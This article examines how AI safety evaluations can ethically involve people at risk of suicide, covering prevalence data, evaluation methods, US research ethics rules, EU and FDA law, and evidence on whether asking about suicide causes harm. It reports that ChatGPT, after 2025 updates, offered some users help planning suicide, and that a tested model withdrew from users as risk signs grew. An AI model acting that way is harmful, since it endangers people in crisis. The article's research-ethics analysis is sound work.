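# Ethical ways to evaluate AI safety with people at risk of harm

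## People at risk and the ways AI assistants are tested

An AI assistant is a program that replies in ordinary language to what its user types or says. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work similarly. Their makers offer them for general use, and people bring them everything from tax questions to thoughts of suicide. A safety evaluation tests how such a program behaves when a bad answer could do harm. When evaluators are concerned with suicidal or psychotic users, the people whose reactions matter most are also the people a badly run study could hurt most. So far, these evaluators have mostly worked with invented users or with volunteers in better health.

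### Who is at risk

A person is at risk when their present state, such as suicidal thoughts or psychosis (a loss of touch with what is real), makes a bad answer from an AI assistant more likely to cause serious harm. For example, a strict diet plan that is harmless to one user can be dangerous to another who has an eating disorder. Diagnosis is only a rough guide to who is at risk, because crises come and go. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who used AI in a crisis, defines a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that a person can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation.

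Suicidal ideation means thoughts of being dead or of killing oneself, and clinicians grade it from passive to active. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead without any thought of acting. Active ideation is the thought of killing oneself, sometimes with a plan and the intent to carry it out. Preparing for or attempting suicide goes beyond ideation. Self-injury without any wish to die is a separate behaviour, though it often occurs in the same people.

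Two instruments appear often in this research. The PHQ-9 is a standard nine-question depression questionnaire whose last question, item 9, asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Item 9 is quick to answer, but a single answer covers both a passing wish to be dead and something much more dangerous. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) separates suicidal thoughts into five levels: (1) a wish to be dead, (2) a general thought of killing oneself, (3) a thought that includes a method but no intent, (4) some intent to act, and (5) intent with a specific plan.

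Neither instrument can predict who will die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred high-risk people would die over the next couple of years. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the evidence, reports that methods relying on risk factors alone do only slightly better than chance. Evaluators therefore cannot tell which volunteers a bad answer will hurt, and have to plan for the whole group.

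### How many of them use AI assistants

The figure that almost everyone cites comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This estimate counts users rather than messages and covers only more severe suicidal ideation, so it would probably exclude someone who writes only of wishing not to wake up. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation of any severity. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

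ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people a week. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million. By August 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), though it did not describe them as weekly users. The 0.15% figure is now more than a year old, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still used it in November 2026. Applying it to a larger number of users assumes that the share has not changed.

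OpenAI's 0.15% estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. When real cases are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users who are planning suicide and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 of whom are planning suicide, it would flag 135 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so roughly one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI published its estimate without the detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the 0.15% may be, or in which direction.

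In a newer study from outside OpenAI, *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found that 0.21% of the conversations involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% had any mental health content. Both are percentages of conversations rather than people and cover far more than suicide, so they cannot replace OpenAI's estimate. But the 23-fold gap between them is a good reason to check what was counted in any such percentage.

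Surveys find much wider use, because they ask about mental health support in general. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody about it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* brings together several surveys, including one of 499 US adults with a past or present mental health condition, 49% of whom had used such systems for support. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had turned to AI for emotional support. Most were already in clinical care, and the most common motive was not wanting to burden other people, rather than lack of care.

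### One death

Sophie Rottenberg, who had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington, died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and later that she was depressed, but neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew that she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which was playing a therapist named Harry. Their conversations took place over months and fill nearly 1,800 pages. NPR reports that her family learned of the conversations months after her death.

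ChatGPT did recommend 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to anyone else. That may be so, but one case cannot establish it, because nobody can know what she would have done without the chatbot. The same caution applies to the press accounts in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of reported delusions, self-harm and deaths after intensive chatbot use. Her case does show that ChatGPT gave the standard advice and that nobody who could have acted on her disclosures ever saw them. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs, including those that emerge over time, and to direct people to human help. Evaluators can check a claim like this in four ways.

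### Four sources of evidence

The cheapest method is the simulated user, a scripted or AI-played person who talks to the system. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote opening disclosures at C-SSRS levels 1, 2 and 4 to 5 and sent them to 17 chatbots. The simulated user then declined each offer of outside help, up to ten times, and changed the subject to medieval history. They ran 2,550 such conversations. Because every chatbot faced the same script, they could compare different chatbots, and newer versions with older ones, on disclosures that it would be wrong to wait for a real person to make. People can also play the user, as in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, where Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 clinicians and trainees speak for five fictional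 clients. Simulation puts no person at risk in front of the system, though those who play the parts or rate the replies do handle distressing material. Its weakness is that nobody is there to be helped or harmed. Nepal and colleagues note that their user had no age, history or circumstances and refused in the same words every time, whereas real people soften, explain themselves or change their minds. Conversation length is another difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that it is still working to make its safeguards hold through long conversations and from one chat to the next. In Varadarajan and colleagues' reading of the literature, no clinically grounded evaluation of a general-purpose chatbot has yet been shown to predict what happens to high-risk users.

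Records of past conversations come from real people, unlike simulations. Examples include Rottenberg's log, OpenAI's weekly traffic, and the public collection that McBain and colleagues used. Researchers can use these records to learn how people in distress write, how often they do so, and how an assistant's answers change over hundreds of turns. Because the conversations are over, studying them adds no new danger from the assistant. The risk is to the privacy of the writers, who confided in a program and mostly did not expect anyone to read their messages. Records usually don't include what the person did after the conversation, which is the most important question, and they cannot show whether a different answer would have changed it. Reviewers may also read them too late to help. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group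 of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave badly to find its faults. They can adapt as they go, which a fixed script doesn't allow, and they can test the whole product as customers use it, including account settings and alerts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. On more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, they wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no alert reached the parent account. OpenAI objected that a link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告*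 (2026), a Chinese news item based on Reuters. A failure in red-teaming shows that the system can fail, but not how often it fails with real teenagers, whose accounts are older and whose conversations are unplanned. The people exposed to harm are the testers, who can be affected even when they are playing a part. When outside red-teamers tried ChatGPT's new voice mode in 2024, some told it at the end that they would miss it, as The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts. The risk may be greater for a tester who has been suicidal.

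Only a field trial follows real people while they use an assistant in daily life and measures what happens to them. If researchers also randomly assign some participants to a different assistant, or to none, they can tell whether the assistant caused any difference in outcomes. The New York Times reports that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day in a month-long study, part of their first work on the chatbot's effect on emotional well-being. Even a study this large may include few people at risk. If the participants resembled ChatGPT's users overall, then by OpenAI's own percentage, one or two of them would have written about suicidal plans or intent in any given week. To learn about people at risk, researchers have to recruit them deliberately, but trials of mental health chatbots have tended to exclude them. Field trials also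 expose participants to the most risk, because the assistant is answering people in real distress.

### Two ways to go wrong

An evaluation can include people at risk without taking enough care to protect them. For example, a team might recruit suicidal volunteers, give them an AI assistant for a month and read the transcripts only at the end. A participant who discloses a plan in the second week would get only the assistant's reply, and may believe that a researcher is reading along. Even a reply that isn't extreme can do harm. Judd and colleagues found that the model they tested became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated, and they warn that a user may experience this withdrawal as dismissal or abandonment. In the hypothetical study, the researchers would be responsible for such harm because they arranged for participants to use the assistant.

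Alternatively, the evaluator can exclude people at risk, which is cautious only within the study itself. The assistant's first real test on suicidal people then happens after general release, when nobody screens the users. Results from healthier volunteers are a poor substitute. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants with suicidal ideation in the past year reported more harmful behaviour from chatbots, and more reliance on them, than participants without it.

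OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows how such a test can run unobserved. After a series of updates, ChatGPT began to act as a friend and confidant, and it offered some users help with planning a suicide. According to a New York Times story carried by Khaleej Times, the company did not see the scale of these conversations because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. OpenAI has since begun to measure signs of suicidal intent in its traffic, but a percentage of weekly users is far less specific than a clinician's knowledge that a particular participant has stopped answering the phone.

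The two mistakes also differ in how likely they are to be discovered. When someone dies in a trial of 200 people, the date is recorded and an investigator working under a protocol must explain the death, but a death among an assistant's million weekly users may never be connected with the assistant. Rottenberg's death was connected with the assistant she used because her best friend asked to see her laptop.

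## What ethics boards and the law require

Investigators have to account for a death in a trial partly because somebody had to approve the trial beforehand. In the United States, an ethics board called an institutional review board (IRB) usually does this. It can approve a study, require changes to it or refuse it, and it can withdraw approval later if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Much of AI companies' testing never comes before such a board, and a study that does may be exempt from most of its review.

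### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

American ethics boards work from three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A national commission published them in 1979 in the Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*.

Respect for persons means letting people who can deliberate make their own decisions and protecting those who cannot. The commission thought the amount of protection should depend on the risk and the likely benefit. It also wanted reviewers to periodically re-examine any judgement that a person lacks autonomy, since the cause, such as a suicidal crisis, may pass.

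Beneficence is a duty to avoid harm and to secure as much benefit as possible. The commission noted that people have to learn what is harmful before they can avoid it, and that learning this may expose someone to harm. A field trial of an AI assistant with suicidal users raises this problem.

Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. One of the commission's examples was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor, rural Black men to observe untreated syphilis. To prevent such exploitation, the commission recommended that researchers first ask less burdened people to accept the risks of research that offers no treatment, unless the research directly concerns the condition of the more burdened group. A test of how an AI assistant affects suicidal people fits this exception. The commission also told reviewers to check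 whether a study needs human subjects at all, which is a good reason to run simulations first.

Federal agencies gave these principles legal force in the Common Rule, a regulation first published in 1991. It stayed almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026). The current wording is in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). To see how a board applies it, suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to give 200 adults with recent suicidal thoughts a general AI assistant for a month and track what happens to them.

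### Research and human subjects

The board has authority over this trial only if the trial is research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The month-long trial clearly qualifies. A company that compares two versions of its assistant to choose one for release has a better argument that its work is not research, because it wants to know only about its own product. The definition depends on the purpose of the work and does not mention publication, though a plan to publish is evidence of a wider purpose.

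The work must also involve human subjects, meaning living people about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting or intervening with them, or by using private information that identifies them. Interventions include changing a person's environment for research, so giving participants an AI assistant and asking them to use it would normally count.

Under this definition, a field trial always has human subjects. A study that uses only simulated users needs no review, because a simulated user is not a living person. Old conversations come under the rule only if the researcher can readily find out who wrote them. In red-teaming, the testers are human subjects if the team measures how the work affects them, but not if it records only the system's answers, which are information about the system.

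### The exemption for benign interventions

Research on human subjects can be exempt, and then no board weighs its risks against its benefits or reviews it each year. The exemption most likely to come up for a chatbot study covers "benign behavioral interventions". It applies only to adults who agree in advance, and only if the researchers collect data through spoken or written answers or through audio or video recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect. The researchers must have no reason to expect participants to find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under noisy conditions, and dividing a small sum of money between oneself and someone else.

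Researchers must also meet a privacy requirement. They can keep records that do not readily identify anyone, show that a leak of the answers would not harm participants' finances, jobs, reputation or legal position, or ask a board for a limited review of how they protect the data.

An advisory committee explained how to apply these rules in a ten-question guide that HHS (2017) published. The committee said the intervention may last from a few minutes to a few hours, all on a single day. Data collection can take longer, but if it is difficult to separate from the intervention, the whole activity has to be brief. In one of the committee's examples, nursing home staff play background music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks. The committee considered this benign but not brief, so the study was not exempt. In another, students use a simulated dating app on which a supposed match always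 rejects them. That study was not exempt either, because many of the students would probably feel ashamed or humiliated, even after the researchers had explained the deception.

By these standards, the month-long trial is not exempt. It lasts far longer than a day, and each conversation is both the intervention and the data. The researchers also cannot call the assistant harmless to suicidal people, because they are running the trial to find out whether it is. Privacy is another obstacle, since the team must be able to identify participants in order to telephone those in danger, and someone whose disclosure of suicidal thoughts leaked could lose their job. The only remaining option is the limited board review, which covers privacy but not the danger of a bad reply.

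A study in which healthy adults spend half an hour asking a chatbot for advice on sleep might well be exempt. So might a short coping exercise with fixed wording that clinicians have approved, because the researchers would know in advance every sentence a participant could receive. They could not know this with an assistant that composes new replies.

The committee's guide is advice, however, and boards can read the exemption more generously. One board did so for a trial of the mental health chatbot Sona. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) call Sona a benign wellness tool, although the trial followed participants for 30 days. The exemption depends on what the intervention could do to the people who use it, even if the product's purpose is wellness.

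### Risk and benefit

If no exemption applies, the board decides whether the risk is minimal. Under the Common Rule, risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A depression questionnaire easily qualifies as a routine examination. The month with an assistant is harder to classify, partly because the rule does not specify whose daily life is the standard. If the standard were the daily life of someone in a suicidal crisis, the board could approve something very dangerous as minimal risk. The separate federal rules on prisoners avoid this problem by using healthy people as the standard.

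A board would have good reason to find that the month-long trial poses more than minimal risk if the researchers assign an assistant, ask people to use it daily or change how it replies. These steps add to participants' exposure. A participant who would have called a friend, for example, might turn to the assistant because the researchers asked them to use it. The best argument for calling the trial minimal risk is that many participants already use AI assistants at home. If the researchers only observe use that would have happened anyway, they add little danger beyond the loss of privacy.

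If the board finds that the risk is minimal, its chair or another experienced member may be able to approve the study alone, and the board can waive informed consent under some further conditions. Neither option is available if the risk is more than minimal. The full board must then meet with a majority of its members present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

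A board can approve a study that poses more than minimal risk, but it must check that the researchers have reduced the risks as far as sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge. It counts only the risks that come from the research itself and leaves aside the possible long-range effects of applying the results, such as those on public policy. So a board should not reject the trial because its findings might encourage more people to confide in chatbots.

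In *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, Nugent, Ballard and colleagues (2019) argue for accepting some risk. They compare suicide with terminal cancer, where patients regularly join early drug trials without expecting any benefit, and nobody sees the deaths that follow as a failure of the research. They think suicide research should be treated the same way, provided that participants can give valid consent and safeguards are in place. But they say researchers should not enrol a psychiatric patient who they suspect may be significantly harmed by taking part, even if the patient wants to join.

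The comparison with cancer trials is weaker for tests of AI assistants than for tests of treatments. A cancer drug trial looks for a treatment for the disease that is killing its participants. A safety test of a commercial assistant may offer participants nothing except closer attention from the research team, while the company gets a better product. But the knowledge it produces is valuable to suicidal people who use these assistants outside any study. An ethics board could reasonably approve the month-long trial for that reason, but it should expect more protection for participants than in a trial that offers them a promising treatment.

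### Fair selection and vulnerability

The board must also find that the selection of participants is equitable. Under the Common Rule, it should pay particular attention to people who are "vulnerable to coercion or undue influence", such as prisoners, children, people whose ability to make decisions is impaired, and those at a disadvantage because of poverty or a lack of education. If some participants are likely to be vulnerable in this way, the study needs additional safeguards.

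Suicidal adults are not on the rule's list of vulnerable groups. An earlier version referred to "mentally disabled" people, but the revision replaced that term with individuals who have impaired decision-making capacity (Simmons University, 2019). Many suicidal adults can understand a study and decide whether to take part, so they do not fit the new wording. The revision also narrowed the meaning of vulnerability. According to PRIM&R, a US organisation for research ethics, two of the three passages on vulnerable subjects previously did not specify the kind of vulnerability, but all three now cover only vulnerability to coercion or undue influence.

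The main danger to a suicidal person who talks to an AI assistant is a harmful reply. Undue influence is also possible, because someone who cannot get any other care may agree to almost anything if the study includes regular calls from a clinician. The Belmont Report warns that an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue influence when a person is especially vulnerable.

Boards can still protect suicidal adults, because the words "such as" before the list leave room for other groups and the requirement of equitable selection gives boards some latitude. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) makes this point to its researchers. It also describes vulnerability more broadly, to include taking on excessive risk and being left out of research for convenience.

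Children and prisoners have their own subparts in the HHS regulations. For children, researchers normally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. A board may approve a study with more than minimal risk if the child may benefit directly. If there is no prospect of direct benefit, the risk can be only slightly above minimal, and the study must be likely to produce important knowledge about the child's condition. Anything riskier goes to the HHS secretary, who consults a panel of experts. In federally funded research, a suicidal person loses these detailed protections for children at 18. For prisoners, the regulations allow only a few kinds of research, and the board must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative.

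Nugent and colleagues argue against adding all suicidal adults to the list. Within a few weeks, suicidal thoughts may disappear in one participant and appear in another who had none at the start. If a study withdraws everyone who reports suicidal thoughts, participants may hide them from staff, which makes the study more dangerous.

In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), the bioethicist Florencia Luna offered an alternative to labelling whole groups as vulnerable. She described vulnerability as layers that come from a person's circumstances. A person can have several layers at once, gain new ones or lose them. For example, two volunteers might have the same score on a suicide scale. One has had passing wishes to be dead for years, sees a therapist and lives with a partner. The other left a psychiatric hospital last week, lives alone and talks to an AI assistant every night.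 A label would put them in the same category, but a board using Luna's approach would consider the second volunteer's isolation, recent discharge and reliance on the assistant. Nugent and colleagues report that suicide risk is highest in the weeks after discharge, so researchers might postpone that volunteer's enrolment. Researchers can also remove some layers, for example by making sure that every participant has a clinician to call.

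Assessing layers of vulnerability takes more work than checking whether participants belong to a listed group. A board can quickly check whether any participants are under 18, but it has to investigate to learn how isolated they are, and two boards may reach different conclusions about the same study. A fixed list also protects people from researchers who would rather ignore a problem. Boards can combine the two approaches by applying fixed rules to children and prisoners and examining the circumstances of everyone else.

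International guidance has moved towards Luna's view. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, has acknowledged since its 2024 revision that vulnerability can depend on context and change over time. It requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them, because exclusion can worsen health disparities. Researchers may include them only if the research responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. The study must also be impossible in a less vulnerable group, unless leaving these people out would perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) advise against treating whole classes of people as vulnerable, and recommend looking at what makes particular individuals vulnerable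 and protecting them accordingly.

On this reasoning, researchers must also justify excluding suicidal people. In practice, they mostly face pressure to exclude them, because many board members fear that even asking about suicide could cause harm. Boards can instead begin by looking for a way to approve such a study. Matthew Nock, a Harvard psychologist who studies suicide and formerly chaired a board there, would do this, according to PRIM&R's *Ethical Challenges in Suicide Research with Matthew Nock, PhD*.

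### Testing that no board reviews

All of this applies to the hypothetical trial because it has a federal grant. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. If an AI company paid for the same trial and ran it with its own staff, the Common Rule would not normally apply. The trial might still be reviewed for other reasons. Maryland, for example, requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal standards, whoever pays for it. Many universities send all their human research to an ethics board, many medical journals refuse to publish studies without ethics approval, and a company can hire a commercial board. But a company that tests a new version of its assistant on its own customers and publishes nothing may never have to get ethics review.

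Koko, a mental health nonprofit, connects people who want emotional support with volunteers who write back to them. In October 2022 it let volunteers use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT, to draft replies, which they could then edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. In January 2023 Koko's co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that recipients had rated the messages written with AI significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. Koko had nevertheless ended the test within days, and Morris explained that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

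Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on people in distress and told them afterwards. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reported the criticism. Morris replied that readers had misunderstood him, and that "people" had meant himself and his team, who found the messages sterile. He said that Koko explained the use of AI when users signed up, and that each message carried a note saying it was written in collaboration with "Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* includes his clarification that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 to chat without their knowledge. New Scientist updated *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) after he clarified the details. However, Edwards points out in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual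 AI mental health experiment* that the introduction to Koko's chat server promised a connection with "real people who truly get you".

If Morris's account is right, recipients could see that AI had helped to write a message. That answers the charge of deception, but it doesn't show that they consented to an experiment. A person may accept an AI-assisted message without realising that the organisation is comparing it with messages from humans to see which works better. The advisory committee's guide to the exemption sets a fairly low standard for agreement. People can agree simply by continuing a task after learning that researchers will collect data from it, but they still have to know about the research beforehand.

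Morris also claimed that the experiment "would be exempt" from the consent requirements because he did not plan to publish it. The Common Rule has no exemption for unpublished work. He later announced a statistical comparison to the public, which makes his lack of a plan to publish weaker evidence that Koko was only improving its own service. The exemption for benign interventions would not have covered the whole test either, because it is limited to adults and Koko also serves teenagers.

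None of this made the test illegal. Gizmodo concluded that Koko neither needed nor received a board's approval. Edwards had said that such research is illegal without consent, but corrected the statement because the regulation applies only to federal research. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs a digital psychiatry division in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond the accepted standard of care should be extremely cautious and disclose more than seems necessary. Morris acknowledged that working outside the formal review process involves a trade-off, and said Koko's clinical advisers would discuss board approval for future work.

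The one real safeguard in Koko's test was that a volunteer could read each draft before it went out. A board might still have asked what a volunteer should do if the recipient was suicidal, and how Koko would find out if a message had done harm. High ratings show that people generally liked the messages, but a few dangerous ones would hardly change the average.

Working with a university does not necessarily lead to full review. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes a study of short self-help exercises that Koko offered to Tumblr users. Some had searched for terms such as "self-harm" or "depression" and then received a direct message from Koko's chatbot. After consulting the board at Stony Brook University, the researchers treated the study as not involving human subjects, on the ground that all the data came from a completely anonymous programme evaluation. Boards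 often take this view when researchers analyse existing data without identifying details, according to *Authors' Reply*, which concerns research on messages to the Crisis Text Line. The view makes sense for researchers who only receive a file of anonymous answers, but anonymity does not protect a person who gets a chatbot's message while searching for self-harm. Under the Common Rule, someone can be a human subject through interaction alone, even if they never give their name.

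### The EU AI Act

Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set rules for testing high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before the systems go on the market. The provider must get a national authority's approval for its testing plan. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. The test can run for up to six months, with a possible extension of six more. Participants must give informed consent beforehand, and they can withdraw at any time and have their personal data deleted. The provider must have qualified people oversee the test. It must also report serious incidents and either respond to them immediately or suspend the test. The test still needs any ethics review that European or national law requires.

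Some of these conditions suit suicidal users poorly. The Act requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. A long-term mental illness may count as a disability, but a sudden crisis in someone who is otherwise well may not. The Act also requires that people can reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This is sensible for software that ranks job applicants, because an employer can rank them again, but nobody can reverse the effect of a cruel or dangerous reply on someone who has read it.

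These articles mostly do not apply to general assistants. They cover the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and the triage of emergency calls, and general conversation is not among them. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would probably be a medical device, for which the EU has separate rules on clinical investigations. The Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but it does not specify how they should protect the testers.

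Under the Act's original timetable, Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, but not these two articles.

### US device rules

American device law can apply to studies that the Common Rule does not cover. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, with some exceptions for software. A clinical study of such a device generally needs a board's approval and the participants' informed consent, even if a company pays for all of it. If the device could seriously endanger participants, the company also needs the FDA's approval before starting the study. The Congressional Research Service notes that a federally funded study of a medical product may have to satisfy both the FDA's rules and the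 Common Rule. The FDA proposed in 2022 to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule but has not finalised the change.

Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it does. A chatbot advertised as a treatment for depression is a device, but one promoted for better sleep or less stress can usually avoid the FDA's device requirements, because the agency does not enforce them for low-risk wellness products. General assistants are not sold as treatments.

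The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices for mental health on 6 November 2025. The FDA had not authorised any such devices at that time. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to adults with depression, and then versions sold without a prescription or used by children. The committee discussed the likely benefits and risks, the evidence a maker should provide before approval, and monitoring once the product is in use. The committee can only advise the FDA, so the meeting did not change the rules for devices or extend them to general assistants.

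A study's purpose can still bring a general assistant under device law. If researchers give patients ChatGPT to see whether it reduces their suicidal thoughts, they are testing it as a treatment and may be running a device study, however OpenAI markets it. If they only measure harm from ordinary use, they make no medical claim for ChatGPT. A privately funded study of this second kind might not need an ethics board's approval under either set of federal rules, even if every participant were suicidal.

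## What taking part in research does to suicidal people

Lakeman and Fitzgerald (2009), in *The ethics of suicide research*, surveyed members of health research ethics committees online about their concerns with studies of suicidal people. Nugent and colleagues report that 65% of respondents were concerned that suicide research might increase or reinforce a participant's risk, partly because it makes people revisit painful experiences. (They call it a 2015 survey, but the paper they cite appeared in 2009.) Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, describe the same 65% more strongly, as believing that taking part would harm patients. In a survey of 28 suicide researchers, many had the same worry.

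Nugent and colleagues call it a myth that asking about suicide can introduce the idea to someone or strengthen thoughts they already have. The feared harm is iatrogenic, meaning it comes from the study, question or treatment itself. There is good evidence that a single set of questions does not cause this harm, but less evidence for surveys that arrive several times a day, and none from trials of AI assistants.

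### Asking once

Researchers can test whether asking about suicide does harm by asking only some people and comparing them with the rest. Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, did this with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned whole classes to a first survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, they asked all the students about suicidal thoughts. Of those whose first survey had included the suicide questions, 4.7% reported such thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others. If the questions had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The two groups also reported similar levels of distress. On a mood questionnaire where higher scores mean more distress, students asked about suicide averaged 5.5 right after the first survey and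 4.3 two days later, compared with 5.1 and 3.9 for the others.

Gould and colleagues also looked separately at students with depressive symptoms, substance use problems or a previous suicide attempt. Being asked the questions did not leave these students worse off. Depressed students who had seen the questions were less distressed than those who had not, and previous attempters who had seen them were less suicidal than those who had not.

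Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, the study would probably have detected a large harmful effect, but a small one is harder to rule out. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the true effect between 0.8 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts and 2.4 points more, and the range should be a little wider because whole classes were assigned together. The result is therefore compatible with no harm, but also with one extra student in 50 having suicidal thoughts two days later.

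Adults with signs of depression are closer to the people an AI trial would enrol. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011) randomly assigned 443 such patients at four general practices to questions about suicidal thoughts or to questions about health and lifestyle, then compared how many in each group felt that life was not worth living 10 to 14 days later. The odds of feeling this way (the probability of having the feeling divided by the probability of not having it) were 12% lower in the group asked about suicidal thoughts, an odds ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from odds a third lower to odds nearly a fifth higher.

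In the screened group, 22.3% of patients said at the start that they had thought about taking their life, and 14.6% said so two weeks later. This drop is not good evidence that the questions helped, because the screened and comparison groups did not differ on the study's other measures of suicidal thinking. People often join a study or see a doctor when they feel especially bad, and many then improve whatever they are asked, so without the comparison group the screening would have seemed to help.

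### What the meta-analyses add

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 studies that asked participants about suicide or showed them material related to it. It found a small fall in suicidal ideation, with an effect size of g = −0.13.

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

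g = (first average − second average) / standard deviation

The full formula for g includes a small correction for studies with few participants. In Kivelä and colleagues' sample, scores on the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, which runs from 0 to 38, had a standard deviation of 8.6. In a similar sample, a g of −0.13 would be a fall of about one point. By convention, researchers call a g of 0.2 small, so this effect is very small.

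Blades and colleagues also found an odds ratio of 0.714 for suicidal behaviour. If 5 in every 100 people would have engaged in such behaviour without the questions or other material, this ratio implies that about 3.6 in 100 would do so after exposure to them.

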